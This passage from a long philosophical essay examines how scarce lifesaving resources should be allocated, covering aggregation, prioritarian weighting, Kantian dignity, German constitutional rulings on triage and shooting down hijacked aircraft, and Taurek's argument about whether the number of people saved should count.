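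In an earlier book, Nagel had suggested that the idea that one person's gain never compensates for another's sacrifice leads to giving first priority to the worst off. McKerlie objects that Nagel doesn't explain how. If no gain to one person can outweigh another's loss, a gain to someone badly off cannot outweigh a loss to someone well off, so priority for the worst off needs a separate reason. McKerlie therefore distinguishes the claim that the separateness of persons counts against utilitarianism from the claim that it supports a particular alternative.

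Steuwer defends a more moderate view, on which an allocator must consider what it can justify to each person individually. He thinks this forbids imposing a severe burden on one person to give very many others minor benefits, but still lets numbers count in some cases. He applies part of this reasoning to animals that have a point of view, and doubts that killing one cow to make the rest of a large herd slightly more comfortable is permissible. If he is right about the cow, the objection to letting trivial benefits outweigh a life does not rest entirely on a worth that only persons have.

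### People as containers of welfare

The philosopher Peter Singer gave the container objection its best-known image. He wrote that one version of utilitarianism treats sentient beings as if they were receptacles for something valuable, so that breaking one does not matter as long as its contents can be moved to another without spilling. Chappell argues in *Value Receptacles* that this image conflates several complaints, and that a utilitarian can answer each of them.

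One complaint is that, if only the amount of happiness matters, it would be an improvement for someone to die in her prime and a slightly happier person to replace her. Chappell replies that utilitarians can count a death as bad in itself when it cuts short a person's plans and projects, in addition to the happiness it prevents. This would add a term to the sum that the QALY lacks. The term resembles the fixed amount *v* that the first section added for each life saved, but its size would depend on what the death interrupted.

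Another objection is that utilitarians care about happiness and only incidentally about the people who have it. Chappell agrees that this would be perverse, but he thinks utilitarians can say that relieving Bob's agony is good because it is good for Bob. To distinguish the two views, he imagines a utilitarian of this kind who comes to believe that some pain is good for Bob in itself. She would lose her basic reason to remove it, while someone who simply wanted less pain in the world would still want to remove it.

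The complaint Chappell takes most seriously is that utilitarians regard people as interchangeable. He imagines Connie, who has enough antivenom for only one of two poisoned people. Saving either would produce the same total welfare, so she feels completely indifferent, as if she had to choose between a $20 bill and two tens. Chappell thinks Connie is making a deep moral mistake. People treat banknotes as interchangeable because they want the money and not any particular note. Connie's indifference shows that she likewise sees the two victims as mere means to total welfare.

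Chappell's solution is to treat each person's welfare as a separate thing worth wanting for its own sake. Someone who sees this will be torn between the two victims, even though she has equally strong reasons to save each. Chappell compares her to an art lover who can save either a great painting or an equally great sculpture. She can still weigh one person's interests against another's, but a larger benefit to one does not cancel a smaller loss to the other. She has nothing to regret if she spends $5 to earn $10, but if she harms one person to help another more, she has reason to regret the harm for the harmed person's sake.

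This reply is harder to apply when the beneficiaries are strangers. The fund may know the patient in A by name but know nothing about the 10,000 people in C, so it cannot have a separate concern for each of them. Chappell answers that a general concern for unknown people's welfare can serve as a placeholder for the particular concerns the agent would have if she knew more.

Chappell shows that someone can add up welfare without thinking of people as containers for it. But his reply concerns the decision-maker's attitude and doesn't change the decision. A committee that values each person separately and then follows the plain sum will still choose C, and the patient in A will have no chance of treatment, however much the committee regrets it. Chappell accepts that critics may still think utilitarianism gives the wrong verdicts about how to act. He denies only that being willing to weigh people's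 interests amounts to treating them as mere means.

Fischer (2024), in *Consequentialism and the separateness of persons*, thinks that existing versions of the objection are too easy for consequentialists to answer, because they attack parts of the theory that its defenders can amend. She looks for the fault in how the theory determines what to do. Norcross addresses the related objection that even if harms and benefits add up to make an outcome better or worse, their sum does not always settle how one may act. He replies that this objection depends on distinctions that almost all consequentialists reject, such as the one between killing and letting die, but their rejection does not prove the distinctions unimportant.

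### Priority to the worse off

Hirose concludes that no interpretation of the separateness of persons is a ground for rejecting aggregation, which is a broader idea than the plain sum. One of his examples is a rule for two people whose welfare levels are *w₁* and *w₂*:

*value of the outcome = ½(w₁ + w₂) − ¼|w₁ − w₂|*

The rule takes average welfare and subtracts a penalty for inequality. If two people have welfare levels of 10 and 50, the value is 30 − 10 = 20, and if both are at 30, it is 30. The rule combines everyone's welfare into one number, but that number depends on how welfare is distributed. Rawls's complaint that distribution is given no weight in itself therefore applies to the plain sum, but not to every way of aggregating.

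Brink (1993), in *The separateness of persons, distributive norms, and moral theory*, defends another form of aggregation, which gives priority to the worse off. He argues that it is compatible with the separateness of persons. Prioritarians usually write the value of an outcome as

*W = f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(wₙ)*

where *wᵢ* is person *i*'s welfare. The function *f* is strictly increasing, so every gain counts for something, and strictly concave, so a gain of a given size counts for less the better off the person already is. The plain sum is the case in which *f(w)* is simply *w*.

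Suppose Carla's welfare is 16 and David's is 64, and an allocator can raise Carla's by 9 or David's by 12. The plain sum favours helping David. If *f* is the square root, helping Carla raises her score from 4 to 5, while helping David raises his from 8 to about 8.72, so the sum of the scores favours helping Carla.

To apply the formula to the three programmes, we need to know how well off the patients are. Suppose welfare is a person's lifetime total of QALYs. The three dying patients are all 30 and have been healthy so far, and the people in C will have 70 QALYs over their lives even without help. Programme A then raises one person from 30 to 70, B raises two people from 30 to 48, and C raises 10,000 people from 70 to 70.005.

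| Function *f(w)* | A adds | B adds | C adds | People C must help to rank first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *w* (plain sum) | 40 | 36 | 50 | just over 8,000 |
| square root of *w* | 2.89 | 2.90 | 2.99 | about 9,700 |
| natural logarithm of *w* | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.71 | about 13,200 |
| −1/*w* | 0.019 | 0.025 | 0.010 | about 24,500 |

Only numbers in the same row are comparable. The square root leaves C in first place, while the logarithm and −1/*w* give more priority to the worse off and move B from last place to first. The prioritarian functions in the table rank B above A because B's two patients start as badly off as A's, and these functions give the most weight to the first years each patient gains. Prioritarians disagree about which function is right, and the formula does not determine the answer. Health services that give severely ill patients extra weight use a much cruder adjustment, which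 a later section examines.

A view can be compatible with the separateness of persons without being supported by it. McKerlie argues that the separateness of persons cannot support a view that merely gives extra value to benefits for the badly off, because such a view includes no claim about how different lives should relate. Suppose, for example, that only one child is affected, who could have a welfare of 20 for certain or an even chance of 5 or 40. The gamble has the higher expected welfare, 22.5. But if an allocator averages the square roots of welfare, the certain 20 scores 4.47 and the gamble 4.28. This method ranks the certain outcome higher even though the child alone would bear any loss and receive any gain. Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve use a one-child version of Nagel's case that involves risk to argue against the priority view. An allocator who wants to respect the difference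 between trades within a life and trades between lives needs more than a concave function such as the square root.

### Enough small benefits

The last column of the table shows that, for any choice of *f*, easing enough mild ailments outweighs preventing a death. Saving the patient in A adds a fixed amount, *f(70) − f(30)*. Easing one mild ailment adds *f(70.005) − f(70)*, which is tiny but above zero. If C helps enough people, its total will exceed the amount that A adds, and also the amount that B adds. Stronger priority raises the number of ailments needed but never makes it infinite.

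Nojoumian (2024), in *Partial Aggregation for Prioritarians*, asks whether prioritarians can avoid this result. They can if they give the worse off absolute priority. One such rule, leximin, ranks outcomes by how well off the worst-off person is, then by the second worst off if there is a tie, and so on. Leximin ranks the programmes B, A, C, however many people C would help. But it has an equally extreme consequence. Nojoumian imagines three people at 20, 40 and 40, and an allocator who can give either 0.1 to the first or 100 to each of the other two. Leximin favours giving the 0.1, and would still do so if the first person could gain only a millionth and the others a million each.

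Nojoumian argues that prioritarians cannot escape both extremes. He thinks that letting many small benefits outweigh a grave harm is the lesser evil, and recommends a function with an upper limit, such as −1/*w*, which rises towards zero as welfare *w* increases but never reaches it. With this function, one fortunate person's enormous gain cannot justify a grave loss to someone badly off. If someone's welfare falls from 2 to 1, the total falls by 0.5, whereas a person at 10 can add at most 0.1, however much she gains. Many small benefits can still outweigh that loss, since 56 people who each rise from 10 to 11 together add about 0.51.

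Some philosophers would instead put a ceiling on the combined value of any number of small benefits. That would protect the patient in A if the ceiling were low enough, but Nojoumian points out that the value of helping one person would then depend on how many others also needed help. Rescuing someone from a danger would matter less if the danger threatened millions than if it threatened hundreds. *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off* also describes the difficulty of blocking trivial benefits to the best off without giving the worst off absolute priority.

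Brink (2020) holds in *Consequentialism, the separateness of persons, and aggregation* that the separateness of persons raises the question of when to aggregate but does not answer it, and he defends aggregating selectively. Under the priority formula, a half-year of mild relief has the same value whether the alternative is treating another mild ailment or preventing a death. Someone who thinks that no number of mild ailments could outweigh a death, but that more of them should outweigh fewer, needs a rule that makes the weight of a small claim depend on the competing claim.

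## Dignity, price and trade-offs between lives

Kant's idea of dignity offers the patient in programme A a simpler protection than a priority formula does. But the two patients in programme B also have dignity, so anyone who appeals to dignity must explain what it requires when someone will die whatever the allocator does.

### Kant on price and dignity

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant distinguishes things with a price, which an equivalent can replace, from things with dignity, which have no equivalent. Skill and hard work have a market price because they meet people's needs, and wit has what he calls a fancy price because people enjoy it even when it meets no need. He attributes dignity only to morality and to humanity so far as it is capable of morality.

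Kant uses "humanity" to mean the capacity for rational choice. *Kantian Dignity and the Allocation of Scarce, Life-Saving Resources* (Kerstein, 2024) takes this capacity to include setting goals, pursuing them rationally and acting from duty. On this view, a person's worth doesn't depend on her health, happiness, intelligence, achievements or even her good conduct. This gives a stronger reason to reject the Seattle dialysis committee's choices than the claim that its members were poor judges of social benefit. The committee ranked patients by their usefulness, which has what Kant calls a price, even though persons have a dignity that is beyond price.

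Kant's Formula of Humanity turns the idea into a command always to treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, as an end and "never merely as a means". The word "merely" matters because a patient does nothing wrong in using her doctor as a means to recovery if she also respects him as a person with goals of his own. Some scholars read the formula as a command always to respect people's dignity, though Kerstein notes that this is not the only plausible reading.

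Respecting dignity is compatible with setting budgets. A health service that turns down an expensive drug is limiting what it pays for a treatment, and the money it keeps can help other people who also have dignity. The bioethicist David Kirchhoffer argued during the pandemic that dignity can justify rationing. In his view, respect for autonomy cannot explain why a hospital may refuse a ventilator to a patient who wants one, whereas dignity explains both why her choices matter and why scarcity can justify overriding them. His argument supports rationing in principle but doesn't settle which patient the hospital should refuse.

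### If lives cannot be compared

Kerstein calls the view that persons have unconditional and incomparable worth "Orthodox Kantianism". On this view, their worth is unconditional because they have it in all circumstances. It is incomparable because it is beyond price and because no group of persons has more or less worth than any other, so five people are not worth more than one.

Kerstein applies the view to a case in which a hospital has one ventilator and two patients. With it, a 13-year-old would live for many decades and a 60-year-old for a few years. Many people think the hospital may give it to the 13-year-old, but an Orthodox Kantian has to disagree. If the hospital chooses her because she will live longer, it treats her as worth more than the other patient. If it chooses her because the 60-year-old has already had a full life, it makes a person's worth depend on her age. On this view,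 the hospital should therefore hold a lottery.

The fund likewise could not prefer programme B for saving two people or programme A for producing more QALYs, so it would toss a coin and give each of the three dying patients an even chance. But if we cannot compare a life with anything at all, the fund also has no basis for putting A ahead of C. To protect the patient in A, an Orthodox Kantian has to add that a life ranks above things that have a price, which is already a comparison.

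Larger numbers make the coin toss much harder to accept. Kerstein imagines an allocator who can save either 50,000 people or five. On the Orthodox Kantian view, the allocator may not choose the 50,000 because many people have more worth than a few. If the allocator tosses a coin instead, there is an even chance that 50,000 people will die so that five can live. Kerstein regards this as a serious problem for the view. An Orthodox Kantian could reply that the view forbids only one reason for saving the larger group, but would then need to find another.

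*Endstation Triage*, a German paper on triage and human rights, takes the stricter position that every triage decision is necessarily wrong because it responds to an inhuman situation. It argues that criteria for choosing patients risk setting lives off against each other, that a lottery looks like an escape from an unpleasant situation, and that all that remains is to insist on Kant's imperative. This is a good argument for buying more ventilators before an epidemic, but it doesn't help a doctor with one ventilator and two patients choose between them, because it treats every available choice as wrong for the same reason.

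### If a life outranks every lesser good

Kerstein proposes an unorthodox account that gives up incomparable worth but keeps much of its protection. Persons have *preeminent* value, which means that no amount of anything other than persons can equal or exceed the value of one person. Unlike incomparable worth, preeminent value allows an allocator to save twenty people rather than one because twenty have more worth. His principle has two parts:

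1. We ought not to use another person merely as a means. This part takes strict priority over the other.
2. If we treat a person in some way, we ought to treat her as having unconditional, preeminent value.

An act that violates the principle is wrong *pro tanto*. The violation counts against the act, but other considerations may still justify it.

Under this principle the hospital may give the ventilator to the 13-year-old without a lottery. Kerstein argues that one way to respect something of special value is to preserve it, and for a longer rather than a shorter time. Australia has a recovery plan for the Wollemi pine, a tree thought extinct until the 1990s, and a museum that respects a great painting protects it from heat and insects. An allocator may likewise try to preserve as many years of personhood as it can. It may also hold a lottery instead, because treating people's worth as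 incomparable is one way of treating it as preeminent.

Other goods play a much smaller role. Suppose we could save only one of two plant species, both with preeminent worth, and one of them produces a blue pigment. The pigment's value is conditional, since it has none if nobody wants it. Kerstein thinks we would fail to respect the other species if we chose on the basis of the pigment, because without it we would presumably have given both an equal chance. Similarly, a conditional good may influence how we treat a person only in ways consistent with how we would have treated her without it.

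This account puts C last, however many people it helps. A would preserve 40 years of life as a person and B would preserve 60. The disability weight is irrelevant because Kerstein treats personhood as a threshold, so someone in poor health is as much a person as anyone else. The fund may therefore choose B outright or toss a coin between A and B. By Kerstein's test, choosing A for its larger QALY total would fail to respect B's patients, because A's total is larger only when better health, which has conditional value, is counted.

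The drawback of this protection against C is that it applies no matter how severe the ailment is. Even if C cured 10,000 people of severe lifelong pain, that relief would not be a person, and no amount of it could equal the worth of one. Kerstein can reply that a pro tanto wrong may be justified overall, but the principle doesn't specify when. Uncertainty raises another difficulty. If a life outranks any amount of comfort, perhaps a one-in-a-million chance of saving a life does too, and then the fund would never pay for pain relief. If it doesn't, the fund needs a rate for trading risk against comfort. The same problem arises again with the US environmental agency's refusal to price lives.

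### Kerstein's test cases

Kerstein compares both Kantian accounts with the Pittsburgh Framework, which doctors at the University of Pittsburgh wrote for the pandemic. Under the framework, patients receive points, and those with the fewest have priority for treatment. A patient gets between 1 and 4 points for her risk of dying in hospital, and 4 more if she will probably die within a year anyway. Frontline essential workers have a point subtracted, and people from highly disadvantaged areas have another subtracted. If patients tie, the younger one has priority when the age difference is large. Otherwise, the tie is broken by lottery.

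| Patients competing for one treatment | Orthodox Kantianism | Kerstein's account | Pittsburgh Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 13-year-old with decades to live; a 60-year-old with a few years | Equal chances | The 13-year-old, or equal chances | The 13-year-old |
| Edward, 70, with ten years to live; Fran, 70, with less than one | Equal chances | Edward, or equal chances | Edward |
| Abby, 7; Bethany, 7, from a disadvantaged area, who would live 20 years less | Equal chances | Abby, or equal chances | Bethany |
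| Danny, 60, with 20 years to live; Cindy, 60, with ten, partly through Danny's fault | Equal chances | Danny, or equal chances | Cindy |

The case of Edward and Fran is meant to count against Orthodox Kantianism. Both are equally likely to die in hospital, but Fran also has a condition such as a brain tumour. Kerstein finds it hard to accept that the hospital must toss a coin between Edward, who would gain ten years of life, and Fran, who would gain less than one.

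Kerstein uses Abby and Bethany to criticise the Pittsburgh Framework. Bethany's shorter life expectancy probably reflects a disadvantage she did nothing to deserve, and saving her would help correct it. But Abby isn't responsible for that disadvantage. Kerstein argues that correcting it has only conditional value, and that without this aim Abby would have had at least an even chance of getting the ventilator. Giving it to Bethany at once therefore treats Abby as worth less.

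Kerstein's last case counts against his account. Danny deliberately blocked health clinics in Cindy's neighbourhood to profit from land speculation, so her diabetes went untreated for longer and will shorten her life. Under Kerstein's principle, the hospital may still save Danny at once, but saving Cindy at once would be disrespectful. This is because, on his account, Danny's bad behaviour does not lower his worth, and no amount of giving people what they deserve can equal the worth of a person. Kerstein admits that many readers will hold this against his view. He adds that saving Cindy might still be right overall, and that his principle doesn't cover every way of failing to respect someone.

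He also admits that people with severe dementia probably fall below his threshold for personhood, and that saving five of them instead of one person would therefore probably fail to respect the dignity of persons. The Kantian idea of dignity protects persons whatever their health or achievements, but it does not protect human beings who have permanently lost the capacity for rational choice.

Kerstein supports his judgements about the cases with discussions among students and colleagues, and with a review of research from five continents in which the public tended to favour younger patients in the pandemic. Neither shows that people make these judgements out of respect for dignity. They may instead think that a long life is a larger benefit than a short one. His account also lets an allocator add up years across people, so Fran can still lose out to a group with more years in total. Because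 he counts years of life as a person instead of QALYs, poor health doesn't count against a patient, but having less time left still does.

### Need instead of benefit

Respect for persons can also lead to a rule that ignores the size of the benefit. In *Meeting Needs and Respecting Persons*, Symons (2019) argues that respecting people means taking seriously each person's claim on our help. In his view, the state should give a lifesaving treatment to whoever has the most severe and urgent health need, even if someone else would gain more from it, and should not add claims together. If needs are equal, it should use a lottery, a waiting list or "first come, first served". He rejects both priority for the young and penalties for people who are responsible for their own illness.

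Symons writes about lifesaving care, but the fund could extend his rule to all three programmes. C would come last because its patients are only mildly ill. The patients in A and B will all die now without help, so their needs are about equally severe and urgent, and a lottery or queue would decide between them. His rule avoids Kerstein's reliance on years of life, but it makes Fran's case harder. She needs the ventilator as urgently as Edward does and is sicker overall, so the rule would seem to favour her unless it treats them as equal. Symons limits the problem by counting a treatment as lifesaving only if it postpones death for a morally and medically significant time. But among treatments that pass that test, one that adds a few months can still count for as much as one that adds ten years.

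### Killing passengers to save people on the ground

A more modest view is that dignity limits how an allocator may treat people but leaves the choice of outcome open. Part of Kerstein's principle works this way. He argues that refusing someone a scarce treatment isn't using her as a means, so the ban on using people doesn't apply to his cases. It doesn't apply to the three programmes either, because if the fund chooses C, it lets three people die but doesn't use them.

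German constitutional law provides an example of such a limit. The country's constitution, the Basic Law, declares human dignity inviolable. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, parliament passed an Aviation Security Act that allowed the armed forces, as a last resort, to shoot down a plane that someone intended to use to kill people. Six frequent flyers challenged the law, arguing that it allowed the state to kill them deliberately. In its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, the Federal Constitutional Court agreed that the provision violated the right to life and human dignity as far as it affected innocent people on board.

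The court held that the state would be treating passengers and crew as mere objects, killing them "as a means to save others". It called the idea that passengers consent to this when they board "an entirely preposterous fiction". It also rejected the argument that the people on board are doomed anyway, because dignity does not depend on how long someone has left to live and nobody on the ground can be sure that they will die. The state has a duty to protect people on the ground, but it may only use means that the constitution allows.

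This is a ban on killing innocent people, however many others the killing would save. It doesn't rule out counting lives when nobody has to be killed. The court even accepted that dignity permits the state to shoot down a plane carrying only attackers, since they are responsible for the danger and can end it. It struck down the whole provision anyway, because the federal parliament had no power to pass it.

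The court's claim that shooting down the plane treats the passengers as means is open to question. The surgeon who kills a visitor for his organs needs the visitor, but the pilot gains nothing from the passengers' presence and would prefer the plane to be empty. Someone who doubts that the pilot uses the passengers can still think that the state wrongs them by killing them.

### Triage in German law

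During the pandemic, people with severe disabilities feared that doctors would rank them low for intensive care, and they asked the court to make parliament act. In *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations* (2021), the court ruled that parliament had violated the constitution by failing to protect them. The court based its ruling on the ban on disability discrimination. It added that respect for dignity "prohibits any weighing of life against life" but still allows parliament to set criteria for allocating scarce lifesaving treatment.

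The court accepted one criterion, a patient's chance of surviving the acute illness with intensive care, reasoning that its use doesn't involve judging the worth of a life. It did not accept long-term life expectancy, because people whose disabilities shorten their lives, or whose doctors wrongly assume so, would regularly lose out. The aim would then be to maximise lifespans instead of securing the patient's survival. This reasoning conflicts with De Lazari-Radek and Singer's rule of minimising the years of life lost, and with Kerstein's view that it is permissible to preserve the most years, at least where a disability accounts for the difference in life expectancy.

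The court's distinction is less clear than its wording suggests. Suppose one patient has an 80% chance of surviving with the last bed and another has a 40% chance. Giving the bed to the first doubles the expected number of survivors, although both patients stand to lose their lives. A hospital that always favors the patient with the better chance will tend to save more people, whether or not that is its aim. The court therefore permits a rule that tends to increase the number of lives saved, but forbids ranking people by the worth of their lives. It did not decide whether a hospital may save two people instead of one when all three have the same chance.

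*Among equity and dignity*, a review of European pandemic guidelines, finds that every guideline it analysed mentions dignity without explaining what it means. Austria's guideline comes close to the German court's position because it rejects remaining lifetime and quality of life as grounds for excluding a patient.

The German parliament responded in December 2022 with a triage law for shortages caused at least partly by an infectious disease. Under its main rules, as described in the Library of Congress's *Germany* (2025), doctors could consider only a patient's current, short-term chance of survival, and not disability, age or frailty as such. Two experienced doctors had to agree, and they could not take treatment away from one patient to give it to another. A contributor to the German legal site Verfassungsblog argued in 2024 that this last ban made all the other rules practically irrelevant,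 presumably because every bed in a full unit already has a patient.

Doctors challenged the law, and the court declared it void in an order dated 23 September 2025 and published that November. Two of the eight judges dissented. The Library of Congress reports that the law restricted doctors' freedom to practise their profession, which only a valid law could justify. The federal parliament had no power to pass this law, so the court did not examine whether its contents were constitutional. The order therefore neither approves nor forbids counting lives, and it doesn't condemn the survival criterion.

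Parliament's duty to protect disabled patients still stands. In *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), Germany's federal and state disability commissioners called on the states to agree on uniform rules without delay. A later commentary on Verfassungsblog complained that the court had first found Parliament in breach of its duty to legislate, then decided four years later that Parliament was not the responsible legislature.

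If the fund used the court's survival criterion, it would have no basis for choosing between A and B, because all three patients will survive if they get help. It could not count B's patients' shorter lives or disability against them. Neither the 2006 judgment nor the triage orders address whether the fund may spend its money on C. Limits on how an allocator may treat people can rule out some reasons for a choice but still leave several choices open.

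### Whether two people give more reason than one

The most natural challenge to Orthodox Kantianism starts from dignity. If the patient in A has a worth that gives the fund a reason to save her, then each of the two patients in B has the same worth, so the fund has the same kind of reason to save each of them. A patient's worth doesn't shrink because someone else is also in danger. The fund then has two such reasons to choose B and one to choose A, so it seems to have more reason to choose B.

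An orthodox Kantian can deny that these reasons combine, on the grounds that two persons do not have more worth than one. But Kant's claim that dignity has no equivalent doesn't establish this. It means that nothing can replace a person who dies, which is compatible with thinking it worse to lose two irreplaceable people than one. A museum director who can save either two unique paintings or a third may save the two without thinking that they make up for the loss of the third.

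A better Kantian reply is that dignity calls for respect, and respecting people is different from producing as much of something valuable as possible. Having more children, for example, doesn't show more respect for persons. Perhaps the fund respects all three patients if it gives each the same consideration, as a fair lottery does. This reply explains why a lottery could be permissible, but it doesn't show that saving the two would be disrespectful, since the fund could consider all three equally and decide that it should leave as few of them as possible without help.

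Kerstein avoids the difficulty by accepting that more persons can have more worth in total. His ban on using people merely as means still takes priority, so the greater worth of five patients would not permit a surgeon to kill one visitor for his organs. The German court's 2006 reasoning allows a similar combination, in which the state must protect people on the ground but may not kill innocent passengers to do so. Dignity can then forbid some ways of saving more people even though the number saved still matters. The philosopher John Taurek rejected even this role for numbers, and his argument does not depend on Kant's claim that persons have incomparable worth.

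## Whether the number of people saved should count

Taurek's *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977) discusses the doctor from the first section, whose drug can save either one patient who needs all of it or five who need a fifth each. All six will die without the drug, so they face the same loss and only the numbers differ. Taurek argues that the numbers alone don't oblige anyone to save the five. If the three dying patients in programmes A and B also face the same loss, his argument implies that the fund need not choose B just because it saves two.

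### Taurek's argument

Taurek first supposes that David, the patient who needs the whole dose, owns the drug and that the five are strangers to him. Taurek thinks David may take all of it. None of the five has a claim to David's drug, so he wrongs none of them, and Taurek infers that they have no claim as a group either. If they told David that their five deaths would be worse than his, he could reasonably ask, "Worse for whom?" For each of the six, the worse outcome is the one in which that person dies.

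Now suppose that someone else owns the drug and has no special obligation to any of the six. Taurek argues that if David may put his own survival first, the owner may also put David's survival first, as he probably would if David were a friend. Many people agree that the owner may save a friend but think he would have to save the five if he knew nobody involved. They need to explain how merely liking David could cancel so serious a duty. An army doctor who had a duty to give the drug to five soldiers could not escape it by saying he preferred someone else. Taurek concludes that the owner never had a duty to save the five.

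Taurek also rejects the idea that five deaths add up to a greater loss. If a fire threatened six equally valuable objects and he could save either five or one, he would save the five, because together they are worth five times as much to him. He doesn't value people this way. He is moved by "the loss to the individual", not "the loss of the individual", and nobody in the case loses more than one life. He thinks it is no less absurd to ask David to consider the larger sum of intrinsic value in five human beings than the larger sum of their happiness. His argument therefore counts as much against the fixed bonus *v* for each life saved as against adding up QALYs.

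If Taurek cared equally about all six, he would toss a coin, which would give each an even chance. He would do the same with fifty people on one side. Otsuka (2000), in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*, and many others read him as saying that we should always toss. Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, points out that Taurek says only what he would do. On this reading, the owner may save David, save the five or toss a coin.

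### Anscombe's question

Elizabeth Anscombe discussed the same case ten years earlier in a short note, *Who is Wronged?* Taurek reports that she was impressed that none of the five can complain of being wronged if the owner gives the drug to the one, David. Each of the five needed a fifth of the drug, but David needed it just as badly. Muñoz notes that Anscombe, unlike Taurek, thought the larger number could be an intelligible reason for saving the five, even though the owner is permitted to save David.

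Anyone who believes in a duty to save the five must answer her question by finding someone whom the owner wrongs, or else accept that an act can be wrong without wronging anyone in particular. Utilitarians can accept this, because they think the owner should bring about the better outcome. Critics who reject C because of what the fund owes to each patient need to find someone who is wronged.

### Parfit's reply

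In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) disputes Taurek's step from what David may do to what the owner may do. Most people think we may give some priority to our own welfare, a permission Parfit calls agent-relative. David may save himself because the life at stake is his own, so an owner with nothing to lose doesn't have the same permission. Someone may perhaps keep his own arm instead of saving a stranger's life, but few people think, as Taurek does, that a bystander may save one stranger's arm and let another stranger die.

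Parfit gives a similar answer about friends. If the owner loves David, David's death would be a terrible loss to the owner too, which could explain why he may save David. If the owner only likes David a little, Parfit thinks it is more plausible to say that he should save the five than to deny that anyone ever should. These replies are convincing because they explain what David and his friends may do without implying that an impartial allocator may do the same. They do not settle whether five deaths are worse than one.

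Parfit thinks five deaths are worse than one. A person with fifty headaches clearly suffers more than if she had one, and Parfit argues that "more" has the same meaning when fifty people have one headache each. It doesn't imply that anyone feels fifty headaches at once. David's preference for surviving doesn't show that the five deaths would be no worse than his, because he can admit that they would be worse and still refuse to give up his life to prevent them.

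Parfit also claims that equal concern requires saving the larger group: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Muñoz argues that the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, and compares the dispute to a choice between voting rules. Under majority rule, the option with more votes wins, while under a unanimity rule, a single opponent can block any number of supporters. Both rules treat voters as equals, since the result doesn't depend on who cast which vote. Counting lives resembles majority rule, while Taurek's view resembles unanimity, because one person's interest in surviving is enough to prevent a duty to save the others.

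### The extra person

Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon have an answer to Anscombe's question that doesn't rely on one outcome being worse than another. Doggett (2009), in *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek*, explains it using an example of three people who need a medicine. If only Alan and Bob need it and there is enough for one of them, the rescuer may save either. Then Christine arrives. She and Bob each need only half as much as Alan, so the medicine could save both of them.

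On Taurek's view, the rescuer may still choose either side. Kamm and Scanlon argue that this is unfair to Christine because her presence makes no difference to the decision. Without Alan, the rescuer would have to save the others, and Bob's claim balances Alan's. If Christine's life matters as much as theirs, her claim should break the tie. In the case of David and the five, the claim of one of the five balances David's, and the other four claims favour saving the five.

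Doggett replies that Christine does make a difference on Taurek's view, because the rescuer may now save her and, if he saves Bob, must save her too. She doesn't change which side he may choose, but on Kamm and Scanlon's view an extra person sometimes doesn't either. On their view, the rescuer must already save Bob and Christine, so if a fourth person, Diane, joins them, she changes only whom he must save on that side. Kamm and Scanlon could say that Christine makes the wrong kind of difference on Taurek's view, but Doggett thinks this merely restates their conclusion.

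Muñoz reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the argument to voting rules. Kamm and Scanlon's argument assumes that one more person's interest must break a tie, which is true under majority rule but not under unanimity. A two-thirds rule also treats voters equally, and one extra vote often doesn't change the outcome. The tie-breaking assumption is plausible, but it doesn't follow from equal concern alone.

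### Whether breaking a tie means adding claims together

Otsuka objects that Kamm and Scanlon add claims together without admitting it. Brooks (2002) explains in *Saving the Greatest Number* that this is a problem for Scanlon because his theory tests moral principles by the objections of individuals, considered one at a time, and excludes the combined objections of a group. Bob's claim alone only balances Alan's, and so does Christine's. Bob's and Christine's claims outweigh Alan's only when the rescuer considers them together.

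Rahul Kumar replied that Christine's claim doesn't strengthen Bob's, and that Bob is simply lucky to be with her. This explains how Bob benefits from Christine's presence, but not why Alan, whose claim is as strong as either of theirs, must lose. Brooks agrees with Otsuka that the argument combines claims, although he thinks it differs from consequentialism in other respects. Zhang's *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* (2024) quotes Scanlon's later remark that the part of his book on aggregation seemed to him "least satisfactory".

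Kamm offers another argument that compares outcomes instead of claims:

1. Alan's death alone would be just as bad as Bob's death alone.
2. It would be worse if Bob and Christine died than if Bob alone died.
3. So it would be worse if Bob and Christine died than if Alan alone died.

Hirose defends this argument as a way to justify saving more people without combining their claims. The first premise requires only impartiality between Alan and Bob, and the second compares outcomes that differ only in whether Christine dies. Muñoz thinks Taurek should reject the first premise. Neither death is worse, but they may be bad in different ways, because one is a loss to Alan and the other a loss to Bob. If so, something could be worse than Bob's death without being worse than Alan's.

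This reply saves Taurek's view but gives it some odd implications. In *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*, Otsuka imagines a drug that can save any one of three dying people, Alan, Bob and Christine. The rescuer then finds a herb that makes the drug strong enough to save any two. It would now be wrong to save only Alan, because the rescuer could save Alan and one of the others. But if the rescuer then learns that the only pair he can save is Bob and Christine, Taurek's view again permits him to save only Alan. Otsuka finds this surprising but not contradictory.

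Muñoz suspects that no argument from neutral premises can settle the dispute, though he considers Taurek's view "extreme, bordering on incredible". The burden still seems heavier on Taurek's side. One can think that five deaths are worse than one without believing that anybody suffers five deaths, or that David must volunteer to die. A critic of aggregation can accept that numbers count when everyone stands to lose the same thing, but she can then no longer object to programme C just because its total adds up claims. She has to explain why people's claims to their lives combine even though the same people's claims to relief from a mild ailment would not outweigh a death.

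### Three lotteries and their cost

An allocator who thinks numbers matter may still want to give David a chance. A coin toss gives both sides the same chance, while a proportional lottery gives each side a chance equal to its share of the people in danger, so David has a 1/6 chance and the five have a 5/6 chance.

Jens Timmermann proposed an individual lottery in 2004. Walden (2014), in *The Aid That Leaves Something to Chance*, explains it with people stranded on two islands. The lottery picks one person, and the rescuer goes to her island to save her. He must also save anyone else there whom he can. If David is alone on one island and five people are on the other, David has a 1/6 chance of being picked. Each of the five has the same 1/6 chance of being picked and a 4/6 chance that a neighbour is picked, so each has a 5/6 chance of being saved.

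| Procedure | David's chance | Chance for each of the five | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Proportional lottery | 1/6 | 5/6 | 10/6, or about 1.7 |
| Timmermann's lottery | 1/6 | 5/6 | 10/6, or about 1.7 |
| Save the larger group | 0 | 1 | 1 |

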